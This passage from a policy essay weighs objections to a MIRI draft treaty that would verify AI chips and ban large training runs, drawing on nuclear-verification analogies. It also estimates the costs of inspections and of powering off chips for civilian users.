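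Two nuclear policy specialists, Panda and James McKeon, raised broader doubts in September 2026. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) argues that AI researchers often mix up two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks whether a country's civilian nuclear programme is really civilian, while arms-control treaties let rival governments check on each other. The MIRI draft combines the two. The Coalition Technical Body would oversee companies' chips, and the United States and China would each run an independent check on the other. Combining them isn't necessarily a mistake, but the draft would need both the IAEA's reach into civilian industry and a level of trust that the two governments have rarely had.

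In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks. Panda thinks nuclear experience is useful for verification even though the wider analogy has problems, and expects the main obstacles to be political, as they were for nuclear weapons.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) questions the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons on command and control, safety, and the idea of AI as a new Manhattan Project. An American president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might harm millions, but the harm from a model comes later, through the people who misuse it. This distinction is useful but has little bearing on whether inspectors can count chips.

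| Objection | Main source | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden stock of chips stays dangerous however many new chips appear | MIRI draft | Durability |
| Monitored chips still work if the inspectors leave | MIRI draft | Durability |
| Controls would affect nearly every industry | AI Frontiers | General purpose |
| Rivals can smuggle chips or make their own | AI Frontiers, Chatham House | Neither |
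| Better algorithms reduce the computing needed | Koopmanschap and Barten, Chatham House | Neither |
| The value of AI has no clear threshold | AI Frontiers | Neither |
| Politics limits verification more than technology does | Panda | Neither |
| Company heads can release dangerous models | Gibbons | Neither |

The critics hardly mention the durability of chips, but it is why the MIRI researchers, who favour counting them, insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones.

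### The burden on civilian users

Most people who use AI would notice little change at first, because the MIRI draft lets existing models keep running. The Coalition Technical Body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. But everyone would go without the more capable general models that companies would otherwise build. The MIRI researchers acknowledge this loss, along with the costs to industry and financial markets and the risk that governments would misuse the new surveillance powers.

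Organisations with their own chips would notice much more. The draft lists every supercomputer as a covered cluster, so a university that used one for climate research would have to admit inspectors. A company with three servers might have to move the servers elsewhere and use them remotely. Before a medium-sized training run, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data, which could include medical records or trade secrets. Inspectors could not take copies, but representatives of two foreign governments might be present.

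Switching chips off could be very expensive. The world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and renting an H100 then cost $2.10 an hour:

20.2 million × $2.10 × 24 hours = about $1 billion a day

This estimate overstates the loss if many chips are idle, and understates it if the work is worth more than the rent. It also assumes that all the chips are powered off at the same time, while the draft requires this only where inspectors have no adequate way to check them. Still, a few months of widespread power-off would cost more than any inspection system in the earlier cases.

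Better monitoring technology would reduce this burden, because fewer chips would have to stay off. But the training ban would still burden users who had done nothing dangerous. Whether that is reasonable depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. The MIRI researchers argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify it. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible would have no reason to accept the draft, even if inspectors could count chips accurately.
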